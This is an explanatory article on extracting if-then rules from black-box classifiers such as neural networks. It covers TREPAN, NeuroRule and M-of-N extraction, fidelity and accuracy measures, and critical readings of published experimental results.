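# Rule-based explanations of black-box models, and learning that alternates between networks and rules

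## What does it mean to explain a black-box model with rules?

Rule-based explanation methods describe a trained machine-learning model in if-then statements. The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes a case described by a set of features and returns one of a fixed number of classes. For example, a bank's classifier might take a loan application with features such as income, existing debt and time in the current job, and return "approve" or "refuse". Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases for which someone has recorded the correct class, called the label.

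A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but cannot explain by reading the model directly. Neural networks are an example, unlike some classifiers that are easy to follow from feature to class. A network passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Even a modest network can have thousands of weights, and inspecting them one at a time does not explain its outputs. A single number in this kind of representation is nearly meaningless without its neighbours, according to *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024). The term "black box" also applies to a model that a company keeps on its own servers, where outsiders cannot see the weights.

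A neural network learns implicitly, storing its knowledge in weights, in a form that no one can simply state. An undated research page, *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise describes structure that a network gains "implicitly" during training and that stays hidden in its architecture. The term has an older, related use in psychology, where it describes human skills. Explicit learning produces statements that a neural network lacks, such as rules, which a person can read, check and edit. Diederich (2008) points out in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that symbolic AI systems both reason with such statements and give them to the user as an explanation.

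### Sets, lists and trees

A rule has conditions, which test features, and a conclusion, which names a class. One rule rarely settles every case, so extraction methods produce several and have to combine them somehow. In a rule list the order matters. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the class. A short list for the bank might run:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
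2. Otherwise, if debt exceeds 40% of income and the applicant has under two years in the current job, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

A decision tree arranges the same tests as branches. It would test missed payments first, then debt, then the job. Each path from the first test to a final class is a rule, and every applicant follows exactly one path.

The rules in a rule set have no order, so each must make sense on its own. Without a default class, the list above becomes four rules: the two refusals, plus "approve if there is no missed payment and debt is at most 40% of income" and "approve if there is no missed payment and the applicant has at least two years in the job". An applicant with no missed payment, low debt and a steady job satisfies both approval rules, which is harmless because they have the same conclusion. If overlapping rules have different conclusions, the set needs a convention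 for breaking ties. According to Diederich, rules extracted from neural networks are often unordered in this way, since users rarely apply them in sequence and they can overlap.

Ciatto and colleagues regard the differences between lists, trees and tables as mostly syntactic, since they can in general be converted into one another. Conversion preserves the outputs, but the choice of format still matters to readers because it can change the number of conditions they have to read. The list above contains three conditions, while the equivalent set without a default contains seven.

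An M-of-N condition ("at least M of these N hold") is more compact. The bank might refuse anyone for whom at least two of these three hold: a missed payment, debt above 40% of income, under two years in the job. Ordinary rules need three conjunctions for this, one for each pair. In general, an M-of-N condition replaces $\binom{N}{M}$ conjunctions, so "at least 5 of these 10" replaces 252. M-of-N conditions also resemble the units of a network. A unit that gives the same positive weight to N yes/no inputs, and switches on when enough of them are present, computes exactly an M-of-N condition. Real units have unequal weights, so the match is only approximate, but Ciatto and colleagues suggest that this resemblance is why some methods that look inside networks use M-of-N conditions.

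Other rule languages include oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold ("if income minus twice the debt is below 10,000"), and fuzzy rules, which let a condition hold to a degree between 0 and 1. Most extraction methods use yes/no conditions that each test one feature.

### Rules out of a network, rules into it

Rule extraction produces rules that describe a trained model. Rule insertion uses existing rules, often an expert's, to build or train a network so that its outputs reflect them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) covered both in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, along with a combination they called rule refinement, which uses a network to improve an existing rule base.

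Their survey also gave the field its classification, and later surveys have mostly built on it. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists its five dimensions: the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, whether it works across architectures and training regimes, the quality of the rules, and the computation required. Quality had four parts. Accuracy is how well the rules match the truth, and fidelity is how well they match the network. Consistency is whether networks from different training sessions yield rules that classify cases alike, and comprehensibility is measured by the number and length of the rules.

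The reasons for extracting rules have changed little since. Diederich, reviewing the motives in the 1995 survey, ranks explanation to the user first, followed closely by access to the system's internal states. Rules can also help an experienced user foresee where a model will fail on new cases, or reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Extracted rules also give an engineer something to compare with a network's specification, though they do not prove that the network meets it. Diederich calls this "about half-way to software verification".

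The best guide to the present size of the field is the review by Ciatto and colleagues, who analysed 132 methods for extraction and 117 for insertion (they say "injection"). They took the first two pages of results for each query on five search engines and followed up the bibliographies of earlier surveys, so their sample is large but not exhaustive. The 132 extraction methods include general-purpose tree learners from 1984 onwards, which count because anyone can train them on a network's outputs. Nearly half of the insertion methods take knowledge graphs, which are collections of subject-relation-object facts, so the number that insert if-then rules is well below 117. El Mekkaoui and colleagues covered only feedforward networks and non-fuzzy rules, and found 89 papers, the earliest from 1988.

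Most methods for extracting rules date from the 1990s to the 2010s, with a lull afterwards and a revival around 2020. Most methods for inserting rules into networks came after 2010, and their number rose sharply after 2015. Ciatto and colleagues sort insertion methods by three strategies: shaping the network's structure to mirror the rules, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the outputs violate them, and converting the knowledge into numbers that the network receives as input. Most extraction methods apply only to classifiers, and the reviewers found none for models trained by reinforcement learning or without labels. They located working code for 27 of the 132 extraction methods and 60 of the 117 insertion methods, and only 21 of those 87 came as reusable libraries.

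The same review proposes joining the two directions in a loop. An engineer trains a network, extracts rules, corrects the ones that look wrong and inserts the corrected rules before training again. The review compares this to debugging a program and presents it as an opportunity, but does not test it.

### Whole models and single predictions

An explanation can be global or local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the cases it might receive. The three-line list above would be one if it matched the bank's model. A local explanation concerns one decision. For a particular applicant it might be "with a missed payment and debt above 40% of income, the output is 'refuse'", which does not apply to applicants who lack those features. A local rule can be short even where a global description would need hundreds of rules. However, in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability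 and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) report critics' complaint that local methods approximate the black box around one input and fail to capture its underlying nature. They also distinguish explaining a black box after training from building a model that people can read from the start, and they argue for more of the second.

### Working from outside or from inside

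Extraction methods also differ in what they need from the model. Pedagogical methods need only its outputs. They submit cases, record the predicted classes and learn rules that reproduce those predictions. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes the best-known early example, TREPAN, which queries a network to grow a decision tree that approximates it. Pedagogical methods don't require the model to be a network, and they are the only option when a company offers access to its model only through an interface.

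Decompositional methods read the weights and activations (the values that the units take for a given input). The classic version finds, for each unit, the combinations of inputs that suffice to switch it on. Suppose one hidden unit in the bank's network switches on when an applicant has both a missed payment and high debt, and another when an applicant has both high debt and a new job. The "refuse" output switches on when either hidden unit does. Substituting the first two statements into the third gives two rules from features to class that don't mention the hidden units. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, this assumes that each unit's activation takes discrete values after training, in the simplest case on or off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also keep a middle category from the 1995 survey, "eclectic", for methods that examine the units but state their rules directly between inputs and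 outputs. Ciatto and colleagues drop this category and count any method that examines the network's internals, even partially, as decompositional. By that standard, nearly half of the extraction methods they cover are pedagogical.

Each approach has a weakness. Ciatto and colleagues expect pedagogical methods to perform worse because they have less information to work with, though this is not a finding of their review. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which introduces an extraction method for modern deep networks, reports that earlier decompositional methods are limited to very small networks because the search space grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For example, a conjunction over yes/no features can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible conjunctions for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. *Bern2Edge* (2026), on compiling networks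 for small devices, still sorts earlier extraction work into pedagogical and decompositional methods.

### Measuring the rules

Take a set $X$ of $n$ test cases. For a case $x$, let $y(x)$ be the true label, $f(x)$ the model's output and $g(x)$ the output of the rules taken together. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) = y(x)\}|}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{|\{x \in X : g(x) = y(x)\}|}{n}$$

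$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{|\{x \in X : g(x) = f(x)\}|}{n}$$

The formula for fidelity does not include the true label. It also leaves out the model's inner workings, so high fidelity does not by itself establish faithfulness, the degree to which the rules reflect what the model computes.

Two further measures apply to a single rule $r$ with conclusion $c$. If $X_r$ is the set of cases that satisfy its conditions, then

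$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{|X_r|}{n} \qquad \text{precision}(r) = \frac{|\{x \in X_r : f(x) = c\}|}{|X_r|}$$

Precision here compares a prediction with the model's output, not with the true label as elsewhere in machine learning. The size of a collection of rules $R$ is either the number of rules or the total number of conditions, $\sum_{r \in R} |r|$, where $|r|$ is the number of conditions in $r$. Size is a crude but useful measure of readability. Diederich warns that the large rule sets people extract from networks may explain little or nothing.

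Suppose the bank now tests its model and the three-line list on 20 applicants whose correct outcomes it knows. The model is right on 16. The list matches the model on 18, and of the other two, the list gets one right and one wrong.

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 15 | 1 |
| **Model wrong** | 1 | 3 |

Fidelity is 18/20 = 0.90, because the model and the rules give different answers for two of the 20 applicants. Both have an accuracy of 16/20 = 0.80, which means four errors each. At that accuracy, fidelity could range from 1.00, if they made the same four errors, to 0.60, if they had no errors in common and so disagreed on eight applicants.

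The first rule in the list, refusal after a missed payment, covers 8 of the 20 applicants, and the model's output is also "refuse" for 7 of them, so the rule's coverage is 0.40 and its precision is 0.875. The other two lines decide the remaining 12 applicants and match the model on 11. Because exactly one line decides each case, fidelity is the average of the lines' precisions, weighted by the share of cases each line decides: 0.40 × 0.875 + 0.60 × 11/12 = 0.90. This calculation doesn't work for a set of overlapping rules, because it would count some cases twice.

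Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that whether rules should correct a model's errors depends on their purpose. Correcting an error makes the rules more accurate but reduces their fidelity to the model, so rules with perfect fidelity would be exactly as accurate as the model. Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing up two projects. If the aim is a readable classifier, the network is only a tool for obtaining one, and fidelity to it should not count. If the aim is to understand the network, fidelity is essential and the accuracy of the rules does not matter. A bank that wants to replace its model would welcome rules that are right about an applicant the model gets wrong. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats applicants would consider the same correction a defect, because the rules need to reproduce the model's mistakes.

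## How are rules learned by querying a model, and does the model add anything to the data?

A pedagogical method trains a rule learner on labels supplied by the trained model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A bank that only wants readable rules probably still has the past applications that trained the network, so it could run a rule learner directly on those. For that bank, querying the network makes sense only if it leads to better rules than the original labels do.

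### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN in 1995, and Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) describes a refined version in detail. Both versions treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem whose target is the network's own function. The network acts as an oracle that returns a class for any complete case. Most decision-tree learners are limited to a fixed set of labelled cases, but TREPAN can generate new ones and use the network to label them.

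A run starts with the training cases. TREPAN sends them through the network and replaces each true label with the network's output. The tree begins as a single leaf that predicts the most common output, and TREPAN then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test that has two branches. Other tree learners usually finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN expands whichever leaf has the most fidelity to gain, using the score

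$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of all cases that reach leaf $n$, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the share of those cases that get the same class from the tree and the network. The product is therefore the share of all cases that reach the leaf and get different classes from the two. A leaf with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02. A leaf with 10% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.60 scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. This order lets a user stop growing the tree at any size and still have a reasonable approximation.

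Each test in TREPAN is M-of-N, meaning that at least M of its N conditions must hold. The search starts from the single condition that best separates the classes and tries adding others one at a time. With each addition, M can stay the same, which makes the test easier to satisfy, or rise by one, which makes it harder. For example, the search could change "a missed payment" to "a missed payment or high debt" (1 of 2) or "a missed payment and high debt" (2 of 2). Craven's version accepts an addition only if a statistical test finds that it divides the cases significantly differently, which guards against long tests that fit chance patterns in the sample.

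An oracle helps most further down the tree, where few training cases remain. If 400 applicants are spread over 32 leaves, each leaf has 12 or 13 on average, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN adds new cases at every node until the sample reaches a minimum size, 1,000 in the 1995 experiments and 10,000 in Craven's. The new cases must satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. Suppose a node lies below "no missed payment" and "at least 1 of: debt above 40% of income, under two years in the job". TREPAN sets the payment history to no missed payment, picks one of the other two conditions at random (the more probable one more often) and makes it true. It then draws the remaining values from distributions estimated from the training data.

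Those estimates treat each feature separately. For a categorical feature, TREPAN uses the observed frequencies. For a numeric feature such as income, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. Drawing income and debt separately can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with almost no income and an enormous mortgage. TREPAN partly compensates for this: when the training cases that reach a lower node in the tree differ significantly from those higher up, it makes new estimates from the cases at that node.

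A leaf becomes final when TREPAN is confident that nearly all possible cases there belong to one class. If every case so far has had the same class, the number it needs is

$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable share of other classes and $z$ is the value from the normal distribution that matches the chosen confidence. At a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, $m$ is 52 cases. The user also sets a maximum number of tests for the whole tree, 15 in the 1995 experiments and 31 in Craven's. In Craven's version, TREPAN then compares the trees of every size it has grown and returns the one with the highest fidelity on cases that it has held back.

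### TREPAN against trees learned from the labels

Craven compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees from the true labels. C4.5 is a standard learner that tests one feature at a time. ID2-of-3+, Craven's improved version of an earlier program, builds M-of-N tests in almost the same way as TREPAN, so the comparison with it is more informative. The figures are percentages on test cases.

| Problem | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity |
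|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both alternatives on five of the six problems. The lead over both was statistically significant on three: protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. On word stress, ID2-of-3+ was significantly better, which Craven attributes largely to the size limit on TREPAN's trees.

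Craven chose the six problems because networks do better on them than tree learners, reasoning that nobody would need to extract rules otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that a tree extracted from a network can keep part of the network's advantage when there is one, but not how often networks have that advantage.

How much of the lead a tree must inherit follows from the definitions of accuracy and fidelity. A tree can be wrong only on cases where the network is wrong or where the tree and the network disagree, so

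$$\text{accuracy}(g) \ge \text{accuracy}(f) - (1 - \text{fidelity}(g, f))$$

For heart disease, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 84.5 − 4.0 = 80.5%, which is higher than that of both directly learned trees. On the other five problems, the guaranteed minimum is lower than the accuracy of the better direct tree, because the network's lead over that tree was too small. TREPAN exceeded the minimum on all five.

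The extracted trees were easier to read than C4.5's on some problems but not others. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 9 tests on average, compared with 153 for C4.5's, and used features 70 times instead of 153. For promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where a gene's transcription starts, TREPAN's trees used features 105 times, compared with 7 for C4.5's.

Craven also removed parts of TREPAN to find out what they contributed. When it learned only from the training cases, with the network's outputs as labels, fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters and word stress. It barely changed for congressional votes or for protein-coding DNA, which already had 20,000 cases. For telephone faults it rose, from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that problem depend heavily on one another, and Craven concluded that drawing their values separately had produced misleading cases. Drawing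 every value uniformly, regardless of how common it was, gave lower fidelity than TREPAN's usual method on three problems, especially telephone faults. These tests measured fidelity, so they don't show how much the invented cases contributed to TREPAN's lead in accuracy.

### How NeuroRule evolves a rule set

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) queries a network in a similar way but searches for rules by simulated evolution, using only the network's outputs. An unrelated 1995 method with the same name prunes a network's connections and then reads rules from what remains.

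The 2026 method builds on *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022), which evolves rule sets directly from labelled data. EVOTER is a close control because both methods use the same rule language, search procedure and settings in the comparison, but EVOTER's rules have to match the true labels, while the 2026 method's rules have to match the network's outputs.

A condition in this language compares a feature with a number or with another feature, and it can first multiply a feature by a coefficient or raise it to a power. For example, "debt is greater than 0.4 × income" is a single condition. A rule joins several conditions with "and", and its conclusion is a class with a numerical weight. When a case satisfies several rules, the method returns the class with the highest total weight. Two rules for "refuse" with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 total 0.7, so they would override one rule for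 "approve" with a weight of 0.6. If no rule applies, the set returns a default class, usually the most common one, so the evolutionary search can focus on the exceptions. The weights make such a set harder to follow than a list of the same length, because a reader has to check every rule and add up the weights.

The search keeps a population of 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation, it picks small groups of rule sets at random and uses the best of each group as parents. It combines two parents by joining the top of one to the bottom of the other, taking a random mixture of rules from both, or merging the conditions of two rules with the same conclusion. Random mutations then change a threshold, add or delete a condition or a whole rule, or switch the default class. The method discards mutations that create a redundant condition or a contradiction, such as requiring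 an age both under 20 and over 30.

NeuroRule scores a rule set by the share of training cases on which the rules give the same output as the network. Kodavanti and colleagues call this the accuracy objective, but it is usually called fidelity. An optional second objective is to minimize the total number of conditions across all the rules.

The method does not merge the two objectives into one score. It uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for optimising several goals at once, which ranks candidates by dominance. One rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Take three rule sets:

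| Rule set | Agreement with the network | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40 |
| B | 0.90 | 5 |
| C | 0.88 | 12 |

B dominates C, because it agrees with the network more often and is shorter. Neither A nor B dominates the other. NSGA-II puts all the undominated sets in a first tier, then the undominated ones among the rest in a second tier, and so on. Sets in earlier tiers are more likely to become parents. Within a tier, sets with few close neighbours in agreement and size are more likely to be selected. This keeps both long and short sets in the population, so the search doesn't settle on one length too early.

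### NeuroRule against rules evolved from the labels

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, using clinical datasets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They split each dataset in three ways by how extreme the feature values were, training the network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. They then tested each model on the remaining cases to see how well it extrapolates beyond its training range. The accuracies below are averages over 10 runs without the second objective. All accuracies in the experiment are measured against the true labels.

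| Dataset and split | Network, in range | EVOTER, in range | NeuroRule, in range | Network, outside | EVOTER, outside | NeuroRule, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.759 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 0.979 | 0.919 | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.908 | 0.938 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
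| Heart disease, 90% | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 0.902 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.857 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 0.749 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.708 |

Rules evolved to match the network were more accurate than rules evolved from the labels in seven of the nine comparisons within the training range, and in eight of the nine outside it. NeuroRule's average lead was only 0.6 percentage points within the range and 1.5 points outside it. Kodavanti and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but report no significance tests, and they show standard deviations only as bands on their learning curves. Some of the test sets must also have been tiny. Shahrzad and colleagues put the breast cancer dataset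 at 561 cases, so the outer 5% would contain about 28 patients, and a single patient would change the accuracy by more than three points.

NeuroRule extrapolated better than the network in seven of the nine comparisons and EVOTER in only five, although Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that both kinds of rule set also extrapolate better. On the 95% split of the breast cancer data, the network was 5.4 points more accurate than NeuroRule outside the training range. When the rules are more accurate than the network, they must also disagree with it, but the paper does not report how often they disagree.

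Adding the second objective made the rule sets far smaller. These are the average numbers of conditions, rounded to one decimal place:

| Dataset and split | EVOTER, one objective | EVOTER, two | NeuroRule, one objective | NeuroRule, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 47.5 | 3.0 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 52.8 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 150.4 | 3.3 | 64.4 | 2.5 |
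| Heart disease, 80% | 61.3 | 11.0 | 132.4 | 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 72.7 | 7.8 | 75.0 | 6.5 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 128.5 | 4.9 | 117.0 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 150.6 | 10.0 | 102.9 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 181.2 | 7.5 | 101.2 | 13.9 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 177.0 | 8.0 | 196.8 | 10.1 |

This reduction matters more to readers than a percentage point of accuracy. An average of 1.5 conditions on the breast cancer data means that some runs ended with at most one condition and a default class. The runs still averaged 0.947 accuracy within the training range. This accuracy reflects the dataset as well as the method, since a single threshold on one measurement must separate most of the malignant cases from the benign ones.

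NeuroRule's condition counts are higher than EVOTER's in 7 of the 18 comparisons, although Kodavanti and colleagues claim they are "consistently lower". On the 90% split of the diabetes data, with both objectives, NeuroRule needed 13.9 conditions and EVOTER 7.5. A third of the published averages, such as 38.625 and 4.8571, cannot be the mean of ten whole numbers, so either some runs are missing or the calculation was more complicated than the description suggests.

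EVOTER also caught up with NeuroRule once the second objective made both methods keep their rules short. NeuroRule was then more accurate in only four of the nine comparisons within the training range and four of the nine outside it, and the average differences were close to zero. EVOTER's accuracy outside the training range rose on all nine splits, by an average of 1.8 points, while NeuroRule's average hardly changed.

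A likely explanation is that the network and the size objective both limit overfitting in much the same way. Rules evolved from raw labels can include extra conditions that fit individual odd cases. Replacing the labels with a network's smoother outputs discourages this, and so does penalizing every condition. If the size objective already prevents most overfitting, the network adds little, and for a reader who wants short rules anyway, the size objective takes less computation.

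There are two reasons to be cautious about these later figures. On all three splits of the diabetes data, EVOTER's accuracies within the training range are identical to three decimals with one objective and with two, even though its rule sets shrank from over 150 conditions to 10 or fewer. This looks like a copying error. Kodavanti and colleagues also chose which rule set to report from each run by its accuracy within the training range, which they define as accuracy on withheld test cases. Selecting on test cases would inflate the accuracy of both kinds of rule set relative to the network's.

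### When the training data are gone

Someone who has a network may not have the data it was trained on, perhaps because the records are private. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by drawing each feature's value uniformly at random between its lowest and highest values in the original data. They generated as many cases as the original dataset contained, labelled them with the network and evolved rules from the labelled cases.

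The rules became less accurate on real cases within the training range for every dataset and split, by 3.8 points on average. The largest drop was on the 95% split of the breast cancer data, from 89.9% to 82.4%. On diabetes, the drop was a point or less on two of the three splits. Kodavanti and colleagues call the overall reduction "slight", but within the training range these rules were also less accurate than EVOTER's on all nine splits. Anyone who still has the labels would do better to use them. The experiment used a single objective, so it does not show whether limiting the size of the rules would have made the loss of accuracy smaller.

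Kodavanti and colleagues blame the network's behaviour in regions where it had little training data. Its outputs there are close to arbitrary, and the rules use up conditions reproducing them. Almost all uniformly sampled points fall in such regions. With 30 independent features, the chance that every value falls in the middle half of its range is about one in a billion, so almost every randomly generated patient has several extreme measurements. Real measurements also rise and fall together, as a tumour's radius and area do, but uniform sampling does not reproduce this relationship.

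### A test on thirty datasets

Three datasets are too few to show whether a teacher helps in general. In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) used 30 datasets, with 25 random splits of each. They trained a black box on only 100 or 400 cases, then used it to label thousands of newly generated inputs. They ran a rule learner on the original and artificial cases together, and compared the resulting rules with those the same learner produced from the original cases alone. Their black boxes were random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many decision trees for a person to read, so the results may not carry over exactly to neural networks.

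Arzamasov and colleagues argued that earlier studies had overstated how good the teacher was. Most had let extracted rules grow to any size, or had compared them with a poorly tuned learner that overfitted the original data. The researchers therefore limited some trees to eight leaves. For others, they tuned the size of the tree learned directly from the data and capped the extracted tree at that size.

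Almost every way of generating inputs improved trees grown without these precautions. But with the precautions in place and 400 original cases, several common methods made the trees worse than using no teacher at all. These included uniform sampling, which NeuroRule uses when the original data are no longer available, and drawing each feature separately from a kernel density estimate, as TREPAN does, although the version tested did not make new estimates further down the tree.

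The four generators that consistently improved accuracy all place new cases close to real ones. SMOTE, for example, creates a new case with values between those of a real case and one of its near neighbours. A full kernel density estimate, which handles all the features together, closed between 20% and 60% of the accuracy gap between the directly learned tree and the black box, but it did not reliably help in individual runs. With a random forest as the teacher and 400 original cases, it improved the size-tuned trees in 479 of 750 runs, made them worse in 207 and made no difference in 64. For RIPPER, a well-known learner of rule lists, it improved accuracy in 490 runs and reduced it in 258.

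One part of the study separates the effect of better labels from that of extra inputs. It concerns subgroup discovery, which looks for one rule that covers many cases of a chosen class and few others. The score is the rule's coverage multiplied by the difference between the share of that class among the covered cases and its share overall. These are the scores for one such algorithm with 100 original cases and a random forest as the teacher, in percent:

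| What the rule learner received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original cases with their true labels | 7.5 |
| The same cases with the forest's class probabilities | 7.7 |
| These plus cases from the full density estimate | 7.9 |
| These plus real cases that had no labels | 8.2 |
| These plus uniformly random cases | 6.6 |

Relabelling the same cases helped a little, and adding realistic inputs helped a little more. Real unlabelled cases were the best source of inputs, even though they were usually fewer than the artificial ones. Adding inputs drawn uniformly more than cancelled the benefit of the new labels. Craven found something similar for telephone faults, where the invented cases did more harm than good because they combined values that do not occur together.

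Arzamasov and colleagues also trained decision trees on the artificial cases alone, and the results were almost the same as when the original cases were included. NeuroRule's losses with random inputs therefore probably come from how it drew those inputs, not from the absence of the original records. However, only someone with access to the data can generate more realistic inputs this way, because a density estimate has to come from real cases. A hospital could release realistic artificial patients in place of its records, but an outsider with only the network could not create them.

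### When can a teacher help?

A network trained on the same labelled cases as the rule learner adds no new observations. It can contribute only its way of generalising, which includes how it treats noise in the labels and what it predicts between and beyond those cases. This improves the rules only if the network generalises better than the rule learner would by itself. For heart disease at the 80% split, EVOTER's rules were already more accurate than the network within the training range, so NeuroRule could gain little by copying the network.

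Smoothing helps when the labels reflect mistakes or bad luck. Suppose ten very similar applicants received loans, and eight repaid while two lost their jobs and defaulted. A rule learner that is allowed enough conditions may add some that single out the two. If it is trained on the network's outputs instead, and the network returns "approve" for all ten, those conditions no longer improve the fit and are left out. Smoothing does harm if the two defaulted for a reason that their features reveal, because the rules then miss a real exception.

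A network that has memorised its training labels cannot smooth them. Its outputs on the training cases are identical to the labels, so a method that queries it only on those cases gives the rule learner the same data it would have had without the network. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report how many labels their network changed, so the size of any smoothing effect in their experiments is unknown. In some of Craven's runs, training continued until the network classified every training case correctly, so any benefit from the network in those runs must have come from the new inputs.

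Unlimited queries address the shortage of cases deep in a tree. They help most with small datasets, and Arzamasov and colleagues generally found larger gains with 100 original cases than with 400. The benefit also depends on how large the rules may grow. A tree with eight leaves needs few cases to place its thresholds well, and most of its remaining errors come from patterns that eight leaves cannot express, which more queries do not fix. This limitation can be severe when the model is a deep network. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes surrogate trees as generally unsatisfactory for deep networks in both accuracy and fidelity, and introduces a different extraction method for this reason.

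Rules learned directly from the data, without querying the network, also agree with it much of the time, so high fidelity doesn't prove that querying helped either. Suppose that on a problem with two classes, a network is right on 90% of cases and directly learned rules are right on 88%. The two must agree on at least 78% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 80%, and the true figure is usually higher because some cases are hard for any model. A fidelity of 85% for extracted rules therefore means little without the fidelity of directly learned rules of the same size for comparison. Arzamasov and colleagues made this comparison, and the four generators that improved accuracy also improved fidelity. If the directly learned rules are as accurate as the network, a bank has little reason to keep the network, which fits Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models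 for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

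## How can rules be read from a network's weights and activations?

Decompositional methods usually start with a single unit, which is simple enough to describe completely. The unit's activation is close to 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is well above a threshold, and close to 0 when the sum is well below it.

Suppose a hidden unit in the bank's network has three yes/no inputs: a missed payment (weight 6.2), debt above 40% of income (6.0) and under two years in the job (5.8). The threshold is 10.9, so no single input reaches it, but any two do, since even the smallest pair adds up to 11.8. Replacing all three weights with their average, 6.0, doesn't change these results, since one input gives 6.0, two give 12.0 and three give 18.0. The unit therefore switches on exactly when at least two of the three conditions hold, which can be written as a 2-of-3 condition.

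Averaging weights can change whether a unit switches on. Suppose the threshold is 11.9. For an applicant with high debt and a new job, the original weights give a total input of 11.8, which leaves the unit off, but the averaged weights give 12.0, which switches it on. A method that averages weights therefore has to readjust the thresholds or accept some errors.

"On" and "off" are approximations too. Networks of the 1990s usually computed a unit's activation $a$ from its total input $t$ and its threshold $\theta$ with the logistic function:

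$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(t - \theta)}}$$

The number $s$ sets how steeply the activation rises. At $s = 1$, a total of 12.0 against a threshold of 10.9 gives an activation of 0.75, so the next layer receives three quarters of the signal the rule implies. At $s = 5$, the same total and threshold give an activation of 0.996.

### M-of-N extraction

The classic search for every combination of inputs that switches a unit on returns three rules for the bank's unit, one for each pair, but it quickly becomes too slow as units gain inputs. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), noticed that the rules from such searches often contained M-of-N patterns, and designed a method that looks for those patterns directly. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, set it out in six steps:

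1. Sort the links into each unit into groups with similar weights.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Remove the groups that do not affect whether the unit switches on.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, with $s$ at 5 or more.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with M-of-N conditions.

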